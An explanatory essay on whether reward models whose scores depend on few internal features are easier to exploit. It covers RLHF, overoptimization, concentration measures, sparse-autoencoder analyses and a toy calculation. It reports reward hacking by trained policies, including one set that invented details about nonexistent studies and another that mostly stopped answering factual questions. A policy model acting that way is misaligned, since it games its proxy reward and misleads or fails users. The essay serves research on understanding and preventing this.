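# Does a reward model that relies on few internal features get exploited more easily?

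## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on judgments, by people or other AI systems, about which of two answers is better. They then use its scores to improve a language model, called the policy. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages developers now use to finish a language model, the one that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

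A reward model's score only approximates what people want. If a developer optimizes a policy against it hard enough, the policy can start writing worse answers that still score well. Inside the network, the score is a sum of contributions from many features of the answer. A handful of features might make up most of that sum in one reward model, and several hundred in another. It is an open question whether this difference affects how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

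### From pairs of answers to a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so the training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one chosen and one rejected. The usual way to get scores out of such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

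The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the network scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, and adjusts it more in the second case. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, which matters when comparing reward models.

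Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products, so the score is w·h plus a constant. The vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians.

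They also point out that, for a given set of activations, fitting the weights is just logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' activation vectors. Weight goes to whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be more accurate, a direction that tracks accuracy lowers the loss; if they also tend to be longer, so does a direction that tracks length, and nothing in the loss tells the two apart. (In practice training adjusts the whole network and not only the last layer, so the features change along with their weights.)

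Because the last layer is linear, splitting h into a sum of parts also splits the score into a sum of parts. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed coefficient, the effect of one unit of that feature on the score. Multiplying the coefficient by how active the feature is on an answer gives the feature's attribution, its contribution to that answer's score. *IR³* works on a reward network reconstructed from a policy's behavior rather than on the original reward model, but the algebra needs only a linear last layer and an autoencoder that reproduces h closely.

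Suppose two reward models both give an answer a score of 2.0. In the first, one feature contributes 1.9 and all the others together contribute 0.1. In the second, twenty features contribute 0.1 each. If that pattern holds across many answers, the first model's reward is concentrated and the second's is spread out. The two models could still be equally accurate on preference pairs.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

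The simpler way is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, and raising n only makes the selection stricter.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Left alone, this can pull the policy a long way from the fluent, sensible model it started as, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

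objective = average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from those of the starting model. It is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting model gave two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is largest when the new policy often writes things the starting model would almost never have written.

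The exact theoretical solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With λ at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about seven times as probable relative to other answers. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that penalizing KL and limiting it are two forms of the same problem, because each value of λ corresponds to some limit on KL, called the KL budget.

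Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 4.5 for n = 256. On the safety and summarization tasks that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested, best-of-n came close to the highest reward that any method could reach for a given KL divergence, while the common training algorithms fell well short. The same KL divergence therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimization under different methods, so a fair comparison between two reward models has to use one method for both.

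### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

The proxy reward is the score that the policy optimizes, and the gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. Ideally the gold reward would be the considered judgment of the people concerned, but that is expensive to collect at every step of an experiment, so researchers tend to use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized against the proxies while tracking the large model's score. As they acknowledge, this setup leaves out any mismatch between the large model and actual people.

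*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, a strict one. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

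But the reversal returns if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns half a point of proxy reward and half a point of true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns no proxy reward and a full point of true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that once the set of policies includes all small variations in probability, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy in the same order.

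Almost every learned reward model is hackable in this sense, whether its score depends on a few internal features or many. The definition also counts policies that no training run would reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward model won't necessarily be hacked. The definition can't rank one reward model against another. That requires a measure that depends on how strongly a policy is optimized against the reward model.

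Overoptimization supplies it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the gold reward as a function of the KL budget K: it rises at first, and past some budget K* it falls, even though the proxy reward is still going up. (This isn't overfitting. The policy really does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts too; the proxy is the wrong target.)

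*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant score, which is 0.2 and 0.3 for the common answers and 1.0 for the rare one. The proxy rewards are therefore 0.62 and 0.48 for the common answers and 0.64 for the rare one. This reward would look fine in almost any comparison drawn from ordinary samples, because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but it scores the rare answer highest even though that answer is the worst of the three.

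Working best-of-n through on these numbers gives the following:

| n | KL from the starting model (nats) | Chance of picking the bad answer | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

As the number of candidates grows, the selection at first mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, and later mostly replaces the good one with the bad one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to belong to an answer whose score overstates its quality.

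Exploitability is how soon, and by how much, the gold reward falls behind the proxy as optimization increases. One measure is the KL budget at which the gold reward peaks, which is 0.47 nats in the table. A lower value means a more exploitable reward model. The other measure is the gap between proxy and gold at a fixed budget. At about one nat, the proxy in the table has gained 0.07 and the gold reward only 0.02. Gao and colleagues report both measures. The gap is meaningful only if the two rewards share a scale, so experimenters first standardize the scores, for instance against a common set of reference answers.

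The two measures can give different results. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models with an ordinary KL penalty. The gold reward leveled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Yet by the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Someone looking only for a peak in gold reward would have found little wrong with these runs, even though the gap shows a great deal of exploitation.

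### Features, cues and what makes them spurious

Surface cues are properties visible in the text, such as length, bullet points and agreement with the user. Internal features are directions or units in the reward model's activations. Cues and features need not match one to one. A reward model might respond to length through a single feature, or through forty features that each pick up a little of it, in which case the reward depends on one cue but many features. Most research on how reward models go wrong concerns cues, so using it to judge whether relying on few features matters requires an assumption about how the model represents those cues internally.

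A feature or cue is spurious if it correlates with quality in the training data but doesn't make an answer better. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to score length, and selecting answers by that score then yields longer ones that are no more informative. Length may also be a real advantage up to a point, but the reward model keeps rewarding it beyond that point. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces the problem to limited preference data, which can't distinguish the true reward from wrong alternatives that fit the same comparisons.

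Whether a feature is spurious is separate from how much the reward depends on it. A reward that depends almost entirely on one feature could be excellent if that feature tracks correctness closely even on unusual answers. If most features are spurious, the reward could be terrible even when it is spread over five hundred of them. When a reward model with one dominant, spurious feature fails, it would be easy to mistakenly blame the feature's dominance rather than its spuriousness.

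### Sooner, or differently?

The hypothesis that concentration matters has two versions. The stronger one is that when two reward models are equally accurate on preference pairs, the more concentrated one has its gold peak at a smaller KL budget, or a wider gap at the same budget.

The weaker version is that reward models relying on few features fail differently from those relying on many. Policies trained against a reward model with few features would all drift in the same recognizable way, such as toward longer answers, while policies trained against one with many features would lose just as much quality through a mixture of small degradations that are hard to describe. This could be true even if the stronger version is false, and it would matter in practice because developers can more easily spot and patch a recognizable failure.

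Equally accurate reward models can fail in different ways. Wang and colleagues matched a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model at 79.8% accuracy and drew their training pairs from one pool. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama-based model mostly stopped answering. Depending on the policy, they left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically with advice on how to look the answer up. But the two reward models were built on different pretrained networks and trained on different amounts of data. The Qwen-based one trained on only 3,000 pairs, which kept its accuracy down to the level the Llama-based one reached with 20,000. We therefore can't tell from this result whether reliance on few internal features contributed to the different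 failures.

Intuitively, a reward model that relies mostly on one feature is easier to exploit because that feature is easy to find and increase. A policy learns by trial and error, and if a single feature accounts for most of the score, it separates high-scoring samples from low-scoring ones on nearly every prompt, so the optimizer will find it early. That feature may also be a poor measure of quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that compressing complicated preferences into one number favors traits that are easy to measure, such as verbosity and deferential formatting. They call these traits "survivor features", and a policy can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning. This explanation of why hacking happens is a conjecture in a survey, but it fits well with the idea of a dominant feature that is easy to produce.

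The opposing intuition is that a policy can exploit many features together even if each has only a small effect on the reward. If a hundred features are each worth a tenth of a point per unit, raising them all by one unit gains ten points, while raising a single feature worth a full point by the same amount gains only one. No single property of the answer need look odd. The optimizer also doesn't have to discover the hundred features one at a time, because each training step adjusts all of the policy's parameters at once. A single feature may also reach a limit, since an answer can agree with the user only so much. Which intuition is right depends on how many features a policy can move together within a given KL budget, and on how much true quality it loses by moving them.

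## How can one measure whether a reward rests on few features?

How many features a policy can move at once depends on what counts as a feature. To compare how concentrated two reward models are, a researcher has to split each model's score into parts, measure the size of each part, and combine the sizes into a single number. Choosing the parts is much harder than doing the arithmetic, and the same reward model can look concentrated or spread out depending on that choice.

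### Splitting the score

The network inside a reward model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models that many open reward models start from. Each layer has two sublayers. An attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Neither overwrites the activation vector. Each adds a vector of its own, so the final activation is a running total:

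h = h_embedding + (attn_0 + mlp_0) + … + (attn_31 + mlp_31)

The score, w·h plus a constant b, splits in the same way:

r = w·h_embedding + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b

This gives 65 contributions that add up to the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that computes them for any reward model with a linear last layer. Just before that layer, these networks normalize h, which amounts to dividing it by a measure of its size. For a single answer, the divisor is a single number, so the parts still add up after each is divided by it. But every part influences the divisor, so changing one part slightly rescales all the others. The library treats the normalization as part of w, which leaves a small inconsistency.

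A sublayer is a crude unit, though. The output of one MLP in these models is a vector of 4,096 numbers and could carry a great many features. A sparse autoencoder gives a finer split. If d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active the feature is on this answer, then h ≈ Σ f_i d_i plus a constant, and

r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + constant

The weight of each feature is therefore the dot product of its direction with the reward vector, and computing it doesn't require running the network again.

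The approximation leaves out w·(h − ĥ), where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, so only the reconstruction error along w matters. An autoencoder could reproduce h well overall and still drop a small component that the score depends on heavily. To guard against this, Beigi and colleagues add a second term to the autoencoder's training loss that penalizes the squared difference between the scores computed from h and ĥ.

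Researchers who use a ready-made autoencoder don't have that protection. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied autoencoders trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model to reward models descended from it. In the first ten layers, replacing an activation with its reconstruction shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Beyond those layers, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the shift in reward became erratic, probably because reward training had changed the later layers more. The errors in later layers are a problem because the formula above is valid only at the last layer. At an earlier layer, w·d_i measures only what a feature adds directly to the final total, not what later layers compute from it. A proper measurement therefore needs an autoencoder trained on the reward model's own final activations. Nadaf estimates that this training takes 8 to 24 hours per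 layer on a single A100, a data-center GPU.

Raw contributions can also mislead because a reward score has no natural zero. A feature that is equally active on every answer adds the same amount to every score, so it never affects which answer scores higher, yet it could have the largest raw contribution. It is better to measure each feature's contribution to the score difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is w·d_i times the difference in f_i, or how much its contribution varies across many answers. Contributions can also cancel. Two features that contribute +3.0 and −2.9 add only 0.1 to the score, but most measures of concentration use absolute values and so count them as two large contributions.

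### From a list of contributions to one number

Take the absolute contributions of n features, sort them so that a_1 is the largest, and call their sum S. The simplest measure is the top-k share:

F(k) = (a_1 + … + a_k) / S

It is easy to interpret but requires choosing a k. The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, avoids the choice by combining the shares for every k:

G = (2/n) Σ F(k) − (n+1)/n

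It is 0 if all contributions are equal and (n−1)/n if one feature accounts for everything.

Security researchers use two measures of the opposite property, evenness. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, took both from earlier work and applied them to malware detectors:

E1 = 2/(n−1) × [n − Σ F(k)]

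E2 = S / (n × a_1)

E1 = 1 − G × n/(n−1), where G is the Gini index. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the contributions become more unequal. E2 compares the sum of the contributions with the largest one and does not depend on how the rest is distributed.

Finally, the participation ratio is the squared sum divided by the sum of squares:

PR = S² / Σ a_i²

One can read it as an effective number of features. If m features contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, it equals m.

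Here are all of these for four imaginary reward models with ten features each:

| Contributions | Top-1 share | Top-3 share | Gini | E1 | E2 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.91, nine of 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One of 0.5, nine of 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Five of 0.2, five of 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

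All the measures order the top two rows the same way, but they differ on the bottom two. The last reward model is more concentrated by the Gini index and E1, because half of its features contribute nothing to the score, but less concentrated by E2 and the participation ratio, because no single feature stands out. The participation ratio seems the more sensible guide to exploitability, since a policy can't exploit a feature that doesn't affect the score.

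The measures disagree much more with sparse autoencoders, which leave almost every feature at zero on any given answer. If the ten equal contributions from the second row are placed in a dictionary of 1,000 features, the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.99 and E2 falls from 1 to 0.01, but the participation ratio stays at 10. Melis and colleagues faced the same problem with a detector that has more than a million possible inputs, most of them absent from any one app, and computed evenness over only 1,000 values per app. Anyone comparing two reward models by Gini or evenness has to fix n in advance, or the result will mostly reflect dictionary size.

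The result also depends on when one averages. Melis and colleagues compute evenness separately for each app and then average the results. Suppose a reward model has ten features and sees ten equally common kinds of prompt, with a different feature supplying 91% of the score on each kind. Its participation ratio is 1.2 when computed for each answer separately, but 10 when the contributions are first averaged over all prompts. Both numbers are correct, and they suggest different failures. If the ratio is low in the pooled data, a single trick might exploit the model on every prompt. If it is low only for individual answers, each kind of prompt would need a different trick, and a policy would take longer to learn them all.

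The weights w·d_i alone don't show whether a reward rests on few features, because a feature with a very large weight contributes nothing if it is never active. Even when the weights are similar, a few features can dominate the reward if they are much more active than the rest. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence on this from linear safety classifiers, which have the same mathematical form as the last layer of a reward model. On held-out data, features selected because their activity repeatedly changed when a prompt was reworded made larger average contributions than features selected for having the largest weights.

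### Contributions in two real reward models

Nadaf applied the layer-by-layer split to two open reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Skywork-Reward has an ordinary last layer that outputs one score. ArmoRM outputs 19 scores for different objectives, and a gating network mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

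The last MLP dominates in both Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. It ranked among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. On Skywork-Reward the two or three MLPs before it were in the top ten almost as often, while on ArmoRM the components below first place varied more. Applying w to the running total after each layer also shows that the preference between two answers forms late. Skywork-Reward reaches half of its final preference only about 90% of the way through the network, and ArmoRM at 64% to 78% on average, with much more variation between pairs.

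Skywork-Reward also uses nearly the same sublayers for every kind of judgment. Nadaf listed the ten most important sublayers for each of the four dimensions and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of sublayers they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 on Skywork-Reward, meaning that two lists shared nine or ten of their ten sublayers. On ArmoRM it was 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared sublayers.

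This is thin evidence that Skywork-Reward is the more concentrated of the two. A sublayer could rank in the top ten on every pair while supplying a modest part of the score. Overlap between lists shows that the same sublayers serve several purposes, but those sublayers could still carry hundreds of separate features. The ArmoRM results also describe a simplified model. ArmoRM has no single reward vector because its gating network changes the mixture from prompt to prompt, so Nadaf used the plain average of its 19 vectors. That average is a reasonable summary, but the contributions computed with it add up to a score that ArmoRM never outputs.

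### Contribution and causal effect

A component's contribution is the amount it adds directly to the final sum. It doesn't measure how the score would change if the component behaved differently, because later components respond to earlier ones. Nadaf tested how much contribution and causal effect differ by running the network on the preferred answer, replacing one sublayer's output with its output on the dispreferred answer, and recording the change in score. Repeating this for all 64 sublayers gives a ranking by causal effect to compare with the ranking by contribution.

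The ranking of components by contribution had little in common with their ranking by effect. If contributions predicted effects well, the rank correlations would be close to 1. On Skywork-Reward they were −0.45 for helpfulness, −0.26 for correctness and −0.07 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. On ArmoRM they were −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08, with a mean of −0.027. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but swapping the late MLPs barely changed the score. The largest effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53 points.

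Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes, whereas nothing downstream can correct damage to an early layer. That may be true of many sublayers, but it can't be true of the last MLP, because only the normalization and the reward vector come after it. Swapping that MLP's output should change the score by roughly the difference in its contribution.

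The discrepancy might come from how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations only at the positions that both texts have. If the dispreferred answer is shorter, the swap stops before the final token of the preferred answer, which is the only token the reward model uses to compute its score. The swap would then leave the last MLP's contribution at that token unchanged. Swaps in early layers would still have large effects, because attention carries the changes forward to the final token. This would produce much the same pattern as Nadaf observed, even without any redundancy.

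The early effects are also suspiciously large. The average gap between preferred and dispreferred answers on Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so a swap that moves the score by 30 points has probably corrupted the network's representation of the text rather than removed the reason for preferring one answer. Nadaf warns that swapping can push activations outside their normal range. Nadaf also acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the causal test covers only three pairs per model. I would not put much weight on the negative sign.

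 The sample is simply too small to show whether the true relationship is negative, absent or weakly positive.

Counting contributions at the last layer can overstate how many features a reward rests on. For example, an early feature that detects bullet points might feed ten late features, each of which adds 0.1 to the score. Measured at the last layer, the reward has ten equal parts and a participation ratio of 10. But disabling the early feature removes all ten parts, so the reward causally depends on one early feature. A policy acts on the text, so it would only need to add bullet points to raise the score, and the spread across late features would offer no protection.

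Causal measures also involve choices, chiefly what to put in place of the removed component. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the individual neurons whose activity differed most from that in the corresponding base model. Setting these neurons to zero affected the reward models' performance more than the alternatives did, so an observational criterion can sometimes pick out components that matter causally. Replacing the activations with their average values instead gave results that varied much more from model to model, and the researchers dropped that version as unreliable.

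### Every linear reward is a single feature in some basis

The participation ratio depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a reward vector w has 100 entries of 0.1, and on some answer all 100 activations equal 1. Each coordinate contributes 0.1, so the score is 10 and the participation ratio is 100. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along w, the activation's coordinate on that axis is 10. Since w has length 1, this coordinate contributes the entire score. The other 99 axes are perpendicular to w and contribute nothing. The participation ratio is now 1, though the reward model and its scores are the same.

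If a reward model's last layer is linear, one can rotate to a basis in which a single feature, the "reward direction", determines the whole reward, or to one in which the reward is spread evenly across many features. Concentration therefore depends on the list of features as well as the reward model, and a claim about it is only as strong as the reasons for choosing that list.

The coordinates of the activation vector are one candidate for the features to count. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied them in language models that generate answers rather than in reward models. They trained a small network to predict, from the activations at the end of a question, whether the model would answer it correctly. They then discarded the inputs to which the small network gave the least weight. Its predictions stayed about as good with fewer than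 1% of the coordinates. A few coordinates are therefore enough for the prediction, though the others may also carry the information. Xu and colleagues caution that their selection may overlap with coordinates that simply have large values.

Sparse autoencoders offer a different list of features, and the choice of list affects what one measures in a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines edits that flip a reward model's preference without changing what the answers mean, such as a paraphrase, or a sentence at the end of the worse answer declaring it helpful and safe. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize the flipped pairs from the difference between the two answers' internal representations. The flipped pairs stood out in autoencoder features because a small set of features shifted strongly, but the same shift was nearly invisible in the raw activations.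 Measuring how concentrated the change was would therefore have given opposite results for the same reward model and texts, depending on which representation was used.

A third option is to name the features in advance. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting activations and computed the cosine between each direction and Skywork's reward vector. Agreement had the highest cosine (0.34) and hedging the lowest (0.245). The agreement direction alone accounts for about 12% of the reward vector's squared length, which is a lot for one direction out of 4,096. But confidence (0.261) and hedging both have positive cosines with the reward vector although they are near opposites, so the six directions probably share a component. Overlapping directions also don't split the score into parts that add up to it, so none of the measures above can be used.

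We want a list of features that a policy can change one at a time. If two features always rise and fall together in anything a policy might write, they count as one feature for exploitation, even if an autoencoder separates them. Sparse autoencoders are a plausible way to approximate this list because their training favors features that occur separately in text, but it doesn't guarantee this separation, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several.

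The text used to train the dictionary also matters. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features for Llama 3.1, trained on reasoning selected by its reward. The high-reward examples were longer than the low-reward ones. A feature that separates the two groups might respond to good reasoning or, as the title suggests, to whether the solution is complete.

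The result also depends on the text used for the measurement. When both answers in a pair have the same length, a length feature contributes nothing to the difference in their scores, so a reward model that depends heavily on length will appear not to. Optimization changes the text too, because as a policy learns to produce more of one feature, that feature's share of the score grows. A reward that looks spread across many features on the starting model's answers could look concentrated on the optimized policy's answers, so a measurement meant to predict exploitation has to be made before optimization.

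The choice of layer can also bias the conclusion. Sun and colleagues found that most of the features that respond to Markdown formatting are in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only layers 0 to 9, where their autoencoders worked. They also ranked features by how strongly and consistently they respond to formatting, not by how much they change the score.

### Building the breakdown into the reward model

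Nadaf proposes, as future work, training a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activations and checking two things: whether a few of the weights w·d_i are much larger than the rest, and whether a small number of features accounts for most of the variation in reward on new answers. The second check is more informative because it measures how much the features contribute to the reward. Nobody appears to have published either result since.

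One way to make the measurement easier is to design the reward model around sparse features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did so with a design they call SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, in the hope of capturing what a whole sentence conveys rather than properties of single words. They then threw away the second half of the network, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and attached a linear layer that reads the sparse features directly. Ordinary preference training adjusted that linear layer and the remaining half of the language model. The score is

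r = Σ z_i w_i

where z_i is the activity of feature i and w_i its learned weight. There is no reconstruction and so no reconstruction error. The sum is the score.

The dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on any answer. This caps the participation ratio at 192 for a single answer. It also makes the Gini index nearly useless over the full dictionary, because even an equal division among 192 features gives 0.997.

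Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe features based on the texts that activate them. A feature that responds to calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one that responds to harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088. To test whether the weights work as they appear to, the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety-related prompts and barely changed for everything else. The design did not reduce accuracy. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, while a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, about twice as many, scored 71.8. Replacing SARM's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4.

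SARM solves the approximation problem, because its reward is an exact sum of feature contributions, but it doesn't solve the causal one. Half a language model computes the sparse features, and preference training adjusts that half. Several features could therefore come to respond to the same cue, yet they would appear in the sum as separate contributions.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a sparse autoencoder but uses far fewer features. It picks the 128 features that are active more often on chosen answers than on rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite tendency, then measures how far an answer's activation points in each of those 256 directions. A small nonlinear network turns the 256 numbers into a score. The score is therefore no longer a weighted sum, and finding each feature's contribution takes a further method such as integrated gradients, which adds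 up the score's sensitivity to a feature along a straight path from a neutral input to the actual one. However, the underlying language model stays fixed, and the experimenter chooses the number of directions. Training versions with 16, 64 and 256 directions on the same preference data, then optimizing the same policy against each, would be a fairly direct way to vary how many features a reward can rest on.

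## Should a concentrated reward be easier to exploit in theory?

It is hard to build two real reward models that differ only in how many features they use, but easy to do so on paper. The example that runs through this section is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that 100 features describe an answer. Across the starting model's answers, each feature is an independent standard normal variable, meaning that its values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two reward models score answers from these features:

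concentrated reward = x_1

spread-out reward = 0.1·x_1 + 0.1·x_2 + … + 0.1·x_100

Both rewards have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (for the second, 100 × 0.1² = 1). The participation ratio of the weights is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. On the starting model's answers, the two sets of scores have exactly the same distribution, so nobody could distinguish the reward models by their scores alone.

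### What the optimizer pays for

Take a KL budget first. With normal features, the optimal policy's reweighting of answers by e^(reward/λ) moves the average of feature i by its weight divided by λ and leaves the width of the bell curve alone. Moving the averages by μ_1, …, μ_100 costs

KL = (μ_1² + … + μ_100²) / 2

With a budget of 2 nats, the squared shifts can add up to at most 4. Under the concentrated reward, the policy uses the whole budget to shift x_1 by 2, which gains 2 points. Under the spread-out reward, it shifts all 100 features by 0.2. This also uses the whole budget, because 100 × 0.2² = 4, and gains the same 2 points, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.

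For any normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain is σ√(2K), where K is the KL budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this as a special case of an exact formula for the gain. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no policy, however trained, can exceed this gain if extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. In experiments, the gain also grows roughly with the square root of K. The number of features does not appear in either theoretical result.

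The two rewards tie because whether a reward is concentrated depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes turns one reward into the other, and it changes neither the distribution of independent standard normal features nor the KL divergence. Concentration can therefore matter only if something else distinguishes the individual features, such as a penalty for changing each one, a harm that each one causes, or a distribution that isn't normal.

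Under other budgets, concentration does make a difference. Suppose the optimizer may change the features by a total of 2. It gains 2 points from the concentrated reward but only 0.2 from the spread-out one, where each unit of change to any feature earns 0.1. If instead each feature may move by at most 0.2, the gains are reversed.

| Limit on the optimizer | Gain, concentrated reward | Gain, spread-out reward | What the gain is proportional to |
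|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2 nats | 2 | 2 | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| Total change of 2 | 2 | 0.2 | Largest weight |
| Change of 0.2 in each feature | 0.2 | 2 | Sum of the absolute weights |

The last column follows from a general rule about norms, which measure the size of a list of numbers. If a budget limits the size of the change in one norm, the largest gain from a linear reward is the budget times the size of the weights in a paired norm, called its dual. An optimizer with a limit on the total change should put all of it into the feature with the largest weight. With a separate limit on each feature, it should push every feature to its limit, which makes the gain proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a limit on the sum of squares, it should move each feature in proportion to its weight.

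It also follows that no measure of concentration can serve as a measure of safety. When a reward has a variance of 1 in this setting, the participation ratio is the square of the sum of the absolute weights, so a higher ratio means a larger gain for an optimizer with a limit on each feature.

Research on linear classifiers in security also found that the best defence depends on how the attacker is limited. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the best defence against a spammer who wants to change as few words of an email as possible is to penalize the largest weight during training, which pushes the weights toward equality. Against an attacker who may change every input slightly, the best defence is to penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. *Sparse DNNs with Improved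 Adversarial Robustness* (2018) likewise finds that sparse weights suit linear models when the limit is on the change to each input, while dense weights can be close to optimal when the limit is on the sum of the squared changes.

### Which budget is realistic?

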